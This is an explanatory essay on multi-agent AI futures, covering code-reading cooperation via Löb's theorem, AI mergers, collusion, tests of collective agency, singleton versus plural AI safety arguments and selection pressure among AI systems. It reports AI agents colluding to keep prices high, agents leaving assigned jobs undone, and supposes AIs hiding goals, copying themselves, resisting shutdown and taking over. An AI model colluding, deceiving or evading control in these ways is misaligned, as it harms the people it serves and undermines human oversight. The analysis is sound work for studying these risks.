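AIs may be able to trust each other in a way humans can't, because one program can read another's code. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

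Now suppose the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither owner can gain by entering a different program, since the remaining CliqueBot would defect against it. Computer scientists call this a program equilibrium. The cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

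*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate even when their code differs. The simplest, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how a theorem by the logician Martin Löb leads two FairBots to cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

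Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any statement φ, if the system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", the system can also prove φ. The argument for two FairBots goes as follows:

1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so φ would be true.
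3. The system can prove step 2 from the FairBots' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove φ.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. A program that simulated its opponent instead of looking for a proof could run forever if the opponent were also simulating it. The basic version of FairBot has unlimited time to search for a proof, but the 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited computing power.

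This would be much harder for real systems. Each would need to see all of the other's code and verify that this code controlled the other's machines and that no hidden copy was running elsewhere. It would also have to prove what the code would do. Nobody can currently prove that a neural network with billions of weights will keep an agreement. It might be easier to write a small program for one narrow task, such as releasing funds when both sides have dismantled a weapon, and prove what that program would do.

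Agents that can read each other's code must also agree on how to divide the gains. The prisoner's dilemma has only one outcome in which both cooperate, but A and B could merge at any weight between 0.42 and 0.72. They could still fail to agree if one would accept only a weight of at least 0.65 and the other only a weight of at most 0.5.

### Economies of scale

One AI could come to run most of the economy without making a deal with its rivals. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing largely because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Staff compete for promotion, hide bad news and need supervision. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's values, nearly all the costs that come from different values would disappear, and companies could become much larger. Companies could grow this way even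 if the AIs had no explicit utility functions to merge.

In a simple model, a company with *n* workers produces *n* units but loses *cn*² to coordination. Its net output is highest at *n* = 1/(2*c*), which is 5,000 workers if *c* is 0.0001. If workers' conflicting values caused 90% of the losses and AI removed that part, the best size would rise to 50,000. If they caused only half, it would rise to 10,000. Dai's argument therefore depends on how much of the coordination loss comes from conflicting values. The experiments with teams of agents suggest that much of the loss would remain, since even copies that shared a goal were slowed by messages, conflicting changes and lost information.

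Dai expects that some countries may put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps one aligned to a single leader, and outcompete countries that refuse. That would sharply reduce the number of separate agents, though not necessarily to one. If several countries had similar AI and reorganised at about the same time, the result would be a few enormous blocs, and one of them would still need a large lead or an agreement to control the rest.

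### Collusion without a merger

In a full merger, the agents give up their separate goals or hand their power to something with a combined goal. Agents that collude keep their own goals and cooperate because doing so currently serves those goals. They can collude without seeing each other's code or proving what they want, so collusion is much easier to start than a merger. It is also easier to end, because any member can leave when a better opportunity appears.

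In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents acting as rival sellers colluded, keeping prices up whether or not they had a private channel. Each seller had a wholesale cost of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

Collusion can last when sellers expect to keep competing with one another. Suppose four sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 20 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 250 a round. A seller that cut its price to 19 would win every customer and earn 900 that round, but if the others responded by pricing at cost, it would earn nothing afterwards. Cheating therefore earns more only if the seller expects the game to last fewer than four rounds. With eight sellers, each earns 125 a round, and cheating earns more if the game will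 last fewer than eight rounds. More sellers should therefore make collusion less stable, but Anthropic's account doesn't break down the results by group size.

Anthropic thinks similar agents can collude more easily, because agents that respond to a situation in the same way don't need to persuade one another. But similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the mutual betrayals in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma showed.

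### A test for a collective agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test for telling from behaviour whether a group has become one agent. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if a model with a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including how it responds to changes.

The test compares two models. The detailed model includes every member, and the simple model replaces the members with one agent that has a goal. A rule τ translates the members' actions into actions of the single agent, and a rule ω translates changes to the members' situation into changes to the single agent's situation. The group passes if, for every change *y* that ω covers,

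τ(*Detailed*(*y*)) = *Simple*(ω(*y*))

where *Detailed*(*y*) and *Simple*(ω(*y*)) are the sets of behaviour that each model allows after the change. In a stronger version of the test, every possible change to the simple model must also correspond to some change in the detailed one.

This test alone is too easy to pass. Any group can count as an agent that values all outcomes equally, since whatever it does is then optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

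The smallest example has two agents with exactly the same goal. Each chooses 0 or 1. Both get a payoff of 2 if they both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose each agent picks the best reply to the other's choice. If both are choosing 1, neither wants to change. The same is true if both are choosing 0, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to nothing. The detailed model therefore allows two outcomes. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 for both, so the simple model allows only that outcome, and the pair fails the test.

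The pair passes if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick 1. If someone raised the payoff for two 0s to 3, both would switch to 0, as a single agent would. A shared goal is therefore not enough to make two agents act as one, because their actions also depend on how each expects the other to respond.

Real groups may act only approximately like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that assumed no change. The model's error was 88.6% smaller than the baseline's when each country used the median vote, and 95% smaller under a voting system with payments that reward honest answers. When a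 randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% larger. How closely a group resembles one agent can therefore depend on how its members make decisions, even when the members are the same.

The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same whatever changes around them. This gives some support to Drexler's hope that fixed services would not combine into a larger agent, but it wouldn't cover services that people keep retraining in response to results.

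A similar test could distinguish a merged firm from a cartel. Suppose one seller's wholesale cost rose from 10 to 15. A single firm that owned all the sellers would move that seller's customers to the sellers with lower costs. In a cartel, the higher-cost seller would resist unless the others paid it to give up its sales. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment all had the same cost throughout, so the experiment can't show how close they came to acting as one firm.

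### Humans outside the agreement

The successor in a merger pursues the goals of the agents that made it. Humans benefit only if at least one of those agents cares about them, or if humans have enough power to demand a share themselves. If only B is aligned in the first example, humans are better off with the merger, because the successor spends 43 units on what they want, whereas a war would leave 28 for this. If neither agent is aligned, humans get nothing from the same merger, however much it saves the two agents.

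Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable AIs if the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs which had merged would need no laws among themselves, so humans could not rely on those laws for protection. Hanson's idea would be more promising if the AIs colluded without merging, since they would still need rules about who owned what. But such rules don't have to protect outsiders. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

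Even when agents settle a conflict peacefully, the people they work for can lose out. After the tournament between Anthropic's three programming agents, for instance, two of the three assigned jobs went undone.

Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals could not easily merge with one that humans don't control, because the other AI could not count on the agreed goal to last. If merging brought large gains, AIs under human control would miss out on them, and their owners would come under pressure to give up that control to compete.

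## Weighing the argument that many agents are safer

Some writers think humans would be safer if several powerful agents stayed separate than if there were a singleton. They give four main reasons: some of the agents would probably be aligned, developers could learn from early failures, rivals would restrain one another, and someone powerful would be more likely to hold good values. The strength of these reasons depends on how many agents must be aligned for humans to be safe, which might be one, a majority, or all of them.

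### The ten-percent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members will be aligned and will advocate for humans. The two philosophers think humans are more likely to survive with a minority of advocates than with a 90% chance of having none.

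They argue that a "critical mass" of aligned agents might protect humans even if most agents were misaligned, and that humans might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

The thought experiment replaces a 10% chance that a single agent is aligned with near-certainty that about 10% of many agents are. If a minority that size can protect humans, their chance of safety rises from 10% to almost 100%, but if it can't, their chance falls to almost zero, because the aligned share of a large population will hardly ever be much above 10%.

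Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that superintelligences might fight long wars in which humans died as bystanders. They say that a one-time gamble on a single agent could be safer if such wars were likely enough. Even a small yearly risk could be enough, because it accumulates. With a 2% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, humanity's chance of surviving would drop below 10% after 114 years. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would take about 2,300 years to drop that low.

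### Repeated chances to learn

In a 2026 essay contrasting "AI monotheism" with "AI polytheism", the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a singleton has to be aligned at the first attempt, because nobody can correct it afterwards. If no single agent can take over, developers can learn from a flawed agent and build a better one, which would probably soon overtake it. Millidge's example is GPT-4. Researchers in 2015 could not have worked out how to align it without seeing it or its precursors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well.

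Learning from failed attempts could make eventual success much more likely. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure teaches developers enough to raise the next attempt's chance by 10 percentage points. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 85%, compared with 41% without any learning.

But developers have to survive their failures. If each failed attempt also had a 20% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the 85% would fall to 55%. They also have to notice the failures, and an agent that hid its real goals would teach them nothing until it acted. A misaligned agent that had copied itself to other computers might also still be running years after better ones arrived.

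Developers can also get repeated chances with only one agent, as long as it is too weak to resist replacement. Millidge's argument depends on every agent remaining correctable. Having many agents helps with this only if the others can contain one that goes wrong.

### Rivals as watchdogs

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science fiction writer David Brin argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete under rules, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets. He expects AIs to soon act too quickly for humans to follow, so he wants them to catch one another's misconduct. They would be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, and would earn rewards such as memory or processing power for exposing a peer. Brin thinks this could keep working as AIs become smarter, because the AIs doing the watching would improve too. A text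 from the Foresight Institute credits the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* with an early and influential version of the idea.

Exposing a plot is easier than stopping one. If a plot needs 20 agents and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. But a report only helps if enough of the other agents are willing and able to act on it. The reward for reporting also has to compete with what the plotters offer. An agent that cared only about resources would turn down a reward of 10 units for a 30% chance of gaining 100, unless it faced a heavy enough punishment for joining a plot that failed.

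Checks and balances among humans work partly because each human can do little alone. A person who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. An AI might not need to recruit anyone, because it could use copies of itself, which would be much less likely to betray it if they shared its goal.

Brin argues that superintelligent rivals would take part in a competitive system because they would want the rewards, might want the rights of citizens, and might see that the system serves them better than rule by one of them. The last motive is plausible for agents that expect to lose a struggle for supremacy, but an agent that expects to win has no such reason.

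On his blog, Brin (2023) agreed with a reader who warned that competition among AIs could turn into an arms race and would need "rules and referees". But a referee strong enough to overrule every competitor would be close to a singleton, like the treaty-enforcing AI in *AI 2027*.

### Dispersed power

Ramez Naam mainly fears concentrated power. In his July 2026 essay *Two AI Futures*, he contrasts a singleton built by the most trustworthy people who happened to get there first with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have proved more resilient and done more for human freedom and welfare, and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks the case that runaway AI is a danger rests mostly on thought experiments, so people who want a singleton bear the burden of proof.

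The historical argument supports dispersing power within a state better than it supports having several independent powers in the world. Citizens of free societies compete under laws that a state enforces. States have had no common ruler for centuries, and that arrangement produced two world wars. But it also gave people somewhere to flee when their own government became murderous, and under a bad singleton they would have nowhere to go.

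A single AI project would have other weaknesses. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for more attention to decentralised futures, warns that such a project would attract ruthless people who wanted to control it, and that a single accident or theft could be catastrophic. One organisation would also probably put less effort into testing its AI for deception than a whole industry would. Rival states might attack before the project was complete if they expected it to give its owner control of the world. The essay also lists serious dangers of decentralisation, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, and doesn't claim to show that many agents would be safer.

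Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, adds that broad access to AI gives defenders the tools to protect their own systems, and that developers should use their AIs to check one another's. He considers several competing companies much less risky than one, and thinks open-weight models further reduce the danger of monopoly.

Naam is mainly concerned with who gets to use AI. If AIs do what their users want, giving them to billions of people spreads human power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are concerned with superintelligences that pursue their own goals. Billions of people could have access to such agents without having much control over any of them, so the case for broad access weakens as AIs become more independent of their users.

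### A better chance that someone powerful has good values

Spreading power among more people or agents also makes it more likely that at least one of them wants to use it well. A toy model shows how much this could matter. In it, the powerful bid for resources throughout the universe after a period of very fast technological progress. Most care only about those in or near our galaxy. About 1 in 10,000 are idealists, who want distant galaxies and would put them to the best possible use. Another 1 in 10,000 are rivals, who want the same galaxies for an incompatible purpose.

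The idealists and the rivals divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers, so with *B* idealists and *R* rivals, the future has *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its potential value.

This gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column also assumes that 1 in a million powerful agents is a destroyer, and that any one destroyer would reduce the value of the whole future to zero.

| Number with power | Average share of potential value | Average share with destroyers |
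|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | 0.002% |

A few idealists achieve so much in this model because hardly anyone competes with them. Once the group is large enough to contain some idealists, adding more members brings little benefit but keeps raising the risk of including a destroyer. Nobody knows how common any of these types are, but across a wide range of guesses, the best group size is between about 10,000 and a million.

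Larger groups can also fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each member values a unit of spending on some common good at a thousandth of a unit spent on private goals. If everyone gives one unit, each member gains only if more than 1,000 take part. Members of a varied group might improve one another's values by arguing, whereas a lone ruler could be surrounded by flatterers.

The model assumes that the powerful differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do. But ten thousand copies of one AI would count as roughly one member, and a small group that seized power together would probably also have similar values. The model also assumes that everyone accepts the result of the bidding, so it can describe how good the future would be if the powerful respected property, but it can't show that they would.

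### How many aligned agents are enough

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two kinds of shared protection. In what he called a weakest-link case, such as a low-lying island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone is flooded. In the other kind, only the best shot counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves the city.

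The same distinction greatly changes estimates of how safe a world of many AI agents would be. In the table, each agent's alignment is independent of the others'.

| What keeps humans safe | Agents | Chance that each is aligned | Chance that humans are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned agent | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| An aligned majority | 20 | 10% | 0.00007% |
| No misaligned agent | 100 | 99% | 37% |

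The first figure is 1 − 0.9²⁰. The second is the chance that at least 11 of the 20 agents are aligned, which is less than one in a million. The third is 0.99¹⁰⁰. With a singleton, humans would have a 10% chance of being safe in the first two cases and a 99% chance in the third. Having many agents is therefore much safer if one aligned agent is enough to protect humans, but much more dangerous if one misaligned agent is enough to cause disaster. For 100 agents to match the singleton's 99% in the third case, each would have to be 99.99% likely to be aligned.

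The argument from an aligned majority depends on how well alignment methods work. If each agent had a 60% chance of being aligned, a single agent would be safe 60% of the time, but 101 agents would have an aligned majority about 98% of the time. If each agent's chance were below 50%, adding agents would make an aligned majority less likely.

The "critical mass" of aligned agents that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention could be anywhere from one agent to all of them. With 100 agents that each have a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least 5 are aligned is 98%. The chance is 55% for at least 10, 7% for at least 15, and 0.2% for at least 20. In this example, the many agents are safer than a singleton with the same 10% chance only if 14 or fewer aligned agents are enough to protect humans.

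Much of the disagreement about whether many agents would be safer comes down to whether one bad agent could kill everyone, which is a question about weapons and defences more than about the value of pluralism. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that building any superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. On that view, humans are in a weakest-link case, and each additional superintelligence adds another chance of extinction. Naam, who supports plural AI, says he would reconsider if he came to believe that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

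### Agents that fail together

The 88% figure also assumes that each agent's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. Suppose all 20 agents learned their values through the same training method, which has a 10% chance of working. If it works, all 20 are aligned, and if it fails, none are. The chance of getting at least one aligned agent is then 10%, and would still be 10% with 20,000 agents.

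Real agents would probably be somewhere in between. If there were a 50% chance that a shared cause decided the outcome for all 20 agents, and they were otherwise independent, the chance of at least one aligned agent would be 49%. If the 20 agents ran on four different models, and agents on the same model always turned out alike, that chance would be 34%. Copies of one model often behave alike in experiments, and rival developers use similar data and methods. The number of agents can therefore greatly overstate the number of independent chances of getting an aligned one.

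The 10% is also ambiguous. It could be a rate, meaning that one in ten agents turns out aligned, or it could express doubt about whether current methods work at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment methods work half the time, and an 80% chance that they never work. A single agent still has a 10% chance of being aligned, but 20 agents have only about a 20% chance of including an aligned one, and adding more agents can't raise that above 20%. The thought experiment treats 10% as a rate, but people who say alignment has a 10% chance of success usually mean something closer to doubt about the methods.

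If one misaligned agent would be fatal, a shared cause of success or failure makes humans safer. Suppose 100 agents each have a 99% chance of being aligned. Humans are safe 99% of the time if the agents all succeed or fail together, but only 37% of the time if each succeeds or fails independently. Variety among AI systems is therefore dangerous in this case, though it is valuable when humans need only one good agent.

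Variety would also make developers split their effort on alignment. Suppose they can put all of it into one method with a 30% chance of aligning every agent, or split it among five methods, each for a different fifth of the agents and each with an independent 10% chance of working. Splitting the effort gives a 41% chance of at least some aligned agents, but only a 0.9% chance of an aligned majority.

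*Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues for deliberately building competing AIs with different goals. It states that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, provided that the agents are independent. If each of 20 agents had a 90% chance of turning harmful, the chance that they all would is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, which is the complement of the 88% calculation. This doesn't measure the risk that *some* of them turn harmful, and in this example at least one almost certainly would.

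To test their idea, the researchers had four chatbots debate ten ethical questions, while a human and two provocative AI models tried to change their opinions. The debates could show whether the models expressed different views, but not that their dangerous failures would be independent, because nothing dangerous was at stake.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claim that fully aligned AI is mathematically impossible, so humans have to rely on a mixture of imperfect agents. They base this on results by Gödel and Turing, which imply that no general procedure can predict what every possible program will do. But these results don't rule out a particular program being safe, or even provably safe. Engineers already prove useful properties of particular programs.

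### Attack and defence

The balance between attack and defence largely determines how many aligned agents humans need. Millidge argues that if attack has a strong advantage, one misaligned agent might do immense damage or take over. If defence is at least as strong as attack, enough aligned agents can contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals.

A simple model connects this to the cases above. Let *k* be the amount of aligned power that it takes to contain one unit of misaligned power. If aligned agents hold a share *a* of all power, they can contain the rest when

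*a* ≥ *k*(1 − *a*)

which is the same as

*a* ≥ *k* / (1 + *k*)

The last column of the table gives the chance of reaching this share with 100 equally powerful agents that each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned power needed per unit of misaligned power (*k*) | Aligned share needed | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 98% |
| 0.11 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.2% |
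| 1 | 50% | Practically zero |
| 99 | 99% | Practically zero |

When *k* is close to zero, one aligned agent can hold off many misaligned ones, and humans are in a best-shot case. When *k* is 1, they need a majority of the agents to be aligned. When *k* is very large, they are in a weakest-link case, where one misaligned agent can overcome many aligned ones. With a 10% alignment rate, defence has to be about nine times as effective as attack for the population to have an even chance of being safe.

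The model treats all misaligned agents as one team, which is too pessimistic if they want different things. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents are aligned, and the largest coalition that would ever attack humans has 30 members. The aligned agents can contain that coalition if *k* is no more than a third. The model may be too optimistic, however, in making all agents equally powerful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", which would make aligned systems slightly less capable because they work under more constraints. If each of the 10 aligned agents had only 80% of the power of a misaligned one, they would together hold 8.2% of all power.

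The value of *k* also varies by area. In computer security, defenders can repair a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the repair. In biology, an attacker might need to release only one pathogen, while defenders would have to detect it, develop a treatment and get it to billions of people. Humans are safe only if the defence holds in every area where an attack could be irreversible. A world could therefore have excellent computer security and still be in a weakest-link case because of biological weapons. A reader replying to Naam's July essay made a similar point by asking what would be good about a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

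Even in computer security, some developers doubt that defence is ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Amodei has access to unreleased models, but his warning is a forecast and doesn't measure *k*. If he is right, humans can't yet count on a few aligned agents to hold off the rest online. But losing control of the internet would be far less severe than extinction, and people could shut down or rebuild many of the affected systems.

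Broad access to AI changes this balance only if it helps one side more. Naam expects it to help defenders, but attackers would get the same models. Giving defenders access some months earlier would help them no matter which side benefits more in the long run.

### Would aligned agents protect humans?

Even a large aligned minority protects humans only if its members are willing and able to intervene. Developers often want an aligned AI to stay within its task, keep out of other people's computers, and ask before doing anything drastic. An agent this cautious would be unlikely to attack humans, but it might also stand by while another agent did.

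Millidge also notes that many measures that prevent a misaligned AI from taking over would prevent an aligned AI from removing its misaligned competitors. If an aligned agent found a rogue copy on a server in another country, for instance, strict rules against breaking into computers would stop it from shutting the copy down. Developers could make an exception for emergencies, but then a misaligned or mistaken agent could claim an emergency.

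Fast attacks could make this worse. If humans needed two days to approve a response and an attack took two hours, the aligned agents would have to act without permission or respond too late. Humans could approve responses in advance, as governments do with air defence, but only for attacks someone had foreseen.

"Aligned" can also mean aligned with a particular owner. An agent that served one company faithfully might defend that company's staff and data centres and ignore everyone else. In the thought experiment, aligned agents care about humanity as a whole, which is harder to achieve than obedience to a customer.

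A more hopeful argument is that aligned agents would at least keep their share of the world's resources. If they start with 30% and can copy any strategy that other agents use to grow, they should on average still have about 30% later. This is quite plausible in peaceful competition, but it fails when the best strategy is destructive. A misaligned agent could start a pandemic or cut off food supplies, and its own machines would keep running. Aligned agents would gain little by copying that, because the humans they were trying to protect would die. They would also have to spend some of their resources on keeping humans alive, which their opponents would not.

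### Rivals that don't care about humans

If none of the agents care about humans, having more of them doesn't improve what they want. If a hundred agents each filled their part of the universe with a different useless object, humans would have no more left than if a single agent had filled all of it. Any benefit would have to come from the agents' effects on one another.

Humans might be useful to one side if two hostile blocs were closely matched. Suppose the blocs hold 49 and 48 units of power, and humans hold 3. Either bloc could gain a majority with human support and might offer protection in return. If the blocs instead held 60 and 37 units, human support could not change which one had the majority, so humans would have nothing to bargain with. Even in the close contest, a bloc might prefer to seize the humans' 3 units, unless it would lose more than it gained or provoke the other bloc.

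Rivalry between powerful states has protected some small states but not others. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them wanted a rival to control it, and the guarantee lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Rivalry did not protect Poland, because its neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria could agree on how to share it. They divided up the whole country between 1772 and 1795, and the first partition even helped them avoid a war with one another.

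Humans would have better prospects if at least one agent cared about them slightly. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Agents that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, and a single agent with a mild preference for human survival might compensate the others for doing so. That would be a best-shot case even if attack were much stronger than defence, because the agent would bargain for humans' safety instead of fighting for it. But this would work only if the other agents kept their agreements and had somewhere else to expand. In the early years, nearly all of their factories, power plants and data centres would be on Earth, and the land and energy that humans depend on would be among the most valuable things they could take.

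## Weighing the argument that competition among agents harms humans

Competition could ruin humans even if no agent wished them harm and the agents never fought each other. Agents that spend resources on humans, or on anything else besides their own growth, grow more slowly than agents that don't. Given enough time, the faster-growing agents would hold nearly everything, including the land and energy that humans need to live.

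### How selection works

Imagine two types of agent. In each generation, one reinvests everything it has, and the other first spends 1% on something else, such as music or care for humans. Whatever the return on investment, the first type's resources grow about 1% more per generation. If the first type starts with a millionth of the second's resources, the ratio between them after *n* generations is about

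0.000001 × 1.01ⁿ

The two types hold equal shares when this ratio reaches 1, at *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,388 generations. After another 460 generations, the type that spends nothing on humans holds 99% of everything.

A type that started out rarer, at one in a billion, would need only about 700 more generations. The size of the advantage matters much more, since a 10% advantage would take 145 generations and a 0.1% advantage about 13,800. The 1,388 generations would last about 35,000 years at 25 years each, 116 years at a month each, and less than four years at a day each.

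The slower type doesn't necessarily become poorer. If its share fell to 1% while the whole economy grew a thousandfold, it would be ten times as rich as before. But the amount of land on Earth is fixed, so one type can gain land only if the other loses it.

Competition has probably left people worse off before. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition for territory spread farming across the world, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger groups tended to win fights over it.

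Modern countries nevertheless keep many practices that seem to hold them back. Assadi points out, for example, that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Countries can keep such practices while they are far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for the most efficient practices to take over. Assadi warns that both conditions may end. If people can get only so much wealth from fixed resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could push it back down.

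### What competition could take away

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described two ways competition could remove what makes life worthwhile. In one, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient modules that have no experiences. Those that hand over the most do best, until the economy is highly productive but contains nobody who can enjoy anything. In the other, minds give up humour, art and play, which humans may have evolved partly to show one another their good qualities. Such displays would only waste time if employers and allies could inspect a mind directly.

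Competitors can also give up something they value even if their values stay the same. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls this a multipolar trap. People compete for one thing, and anyone can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. In one example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month if the water is clean. Waste from one farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699, and each of them can then gain $299 by doing the same.

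A reply called *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the pessimism comes from assuming that people are entirely selfish, and that 95% selfishness would give a much better result. If "95% selfish" means counting a dollar that somebody else loses as worth five cents, that wouldn't save this lake. The farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter and costs the others $999, which he would count as only about $50. To keep it on, he would have to care about their losses about 30% as much as his own. With 6,000 farms on the lake, 5% would be just enough, because his waste would harm many more people. A little kindness can therefore prevent the most destructive choices but still leave many harmful ones.

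### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without biological reproduction, because developers building a new model reuse the data and methods that worked last time, and their competitors imitate whatever sells.

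The Price equation, on which Hendrycks relies, describes how the average of any trait changes. Let *z* be the share of its resources that an agent spends on humans, and *w* the factor by which its resources multiply in a generation. With a bar for an average, the change in average spending is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) / w̄

The first term depends on the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is negative if agents that spend more on humans grow less. The second term is the average effect of differences between agents and their successors. Suppose half of all resources belong to agents that spend 10% on humans and grow by a factor of 1.8 each generation, and half to agents that spend nothing on humans and double. If successors copy their predecessors exactly, the second term is zero, but average spending on humans still falls from 5% to 4.7% in one generation.

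Hendrycks expects companies to create selection pressure that makes some AIs spread, even if those AIs don't want to. An AI told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught", so the second will tend to earn more. An AI that is hard to switch off is also more likely to stay in use.

But people do much of the selecting, and they can select for safety. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that were safe to live with, and customers would soon leave a company whose AI robbed them. Hendrycks replies that an AI that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is. Human selection will therefore probably remove the faults that people notice and leave, or even encourage, those they don't.

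Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI that automates a job and leaves a worker unemployed counts as selfish, whatever its goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Selfish behaviour in this sense is already common, but it is weak evidence that AIs will come to attack or deceive people.

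The speed of the process is uncertain too. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves up to thousands of times an hour, and at 1,000 an hour, 1,388 modifications would take less than an hour and a half. But a modification counts as a generation only if the better versions have time to win resources from the others, and winning customers or building data centres takes months or years. If each generation took three months, a type that started at one in a million would need about 350 years to draw level if it had a 1% advantage, or 36 years if it had a 10% advantage.

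### Hanson's more favourable view

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) accepts strong competition and still thinks the result could be good. The book describes a world of "ems", or emulations of human brains, in which anyone with a computer can copy a productive em, so the supply of workers grows until wages barely cover the cost of running one. Hanson estimates that nearly all wages would fall to about four times that cost or less once companies could choose among copies of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced, and most would be temporary copies that ended after a short task.

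Low wages would not make ems hungry or ill, since they have no bodies to feed, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most humans before industrialisation, and almost all animals, also lived near subsistence. Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist, and there would be an enormous number of them. On a utilitarian view, which adds up everyone's welfare, that counts strongly in favour of a world of ems.

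Humans would lose their jobs but could live on their investments. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says that humans would collectively be rich and get richer fast, while the ems crowded into a few dense cities and left the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. He describes this future without advocating it. People who owned nothing would need insurance or support, so he advises preparing in advance.

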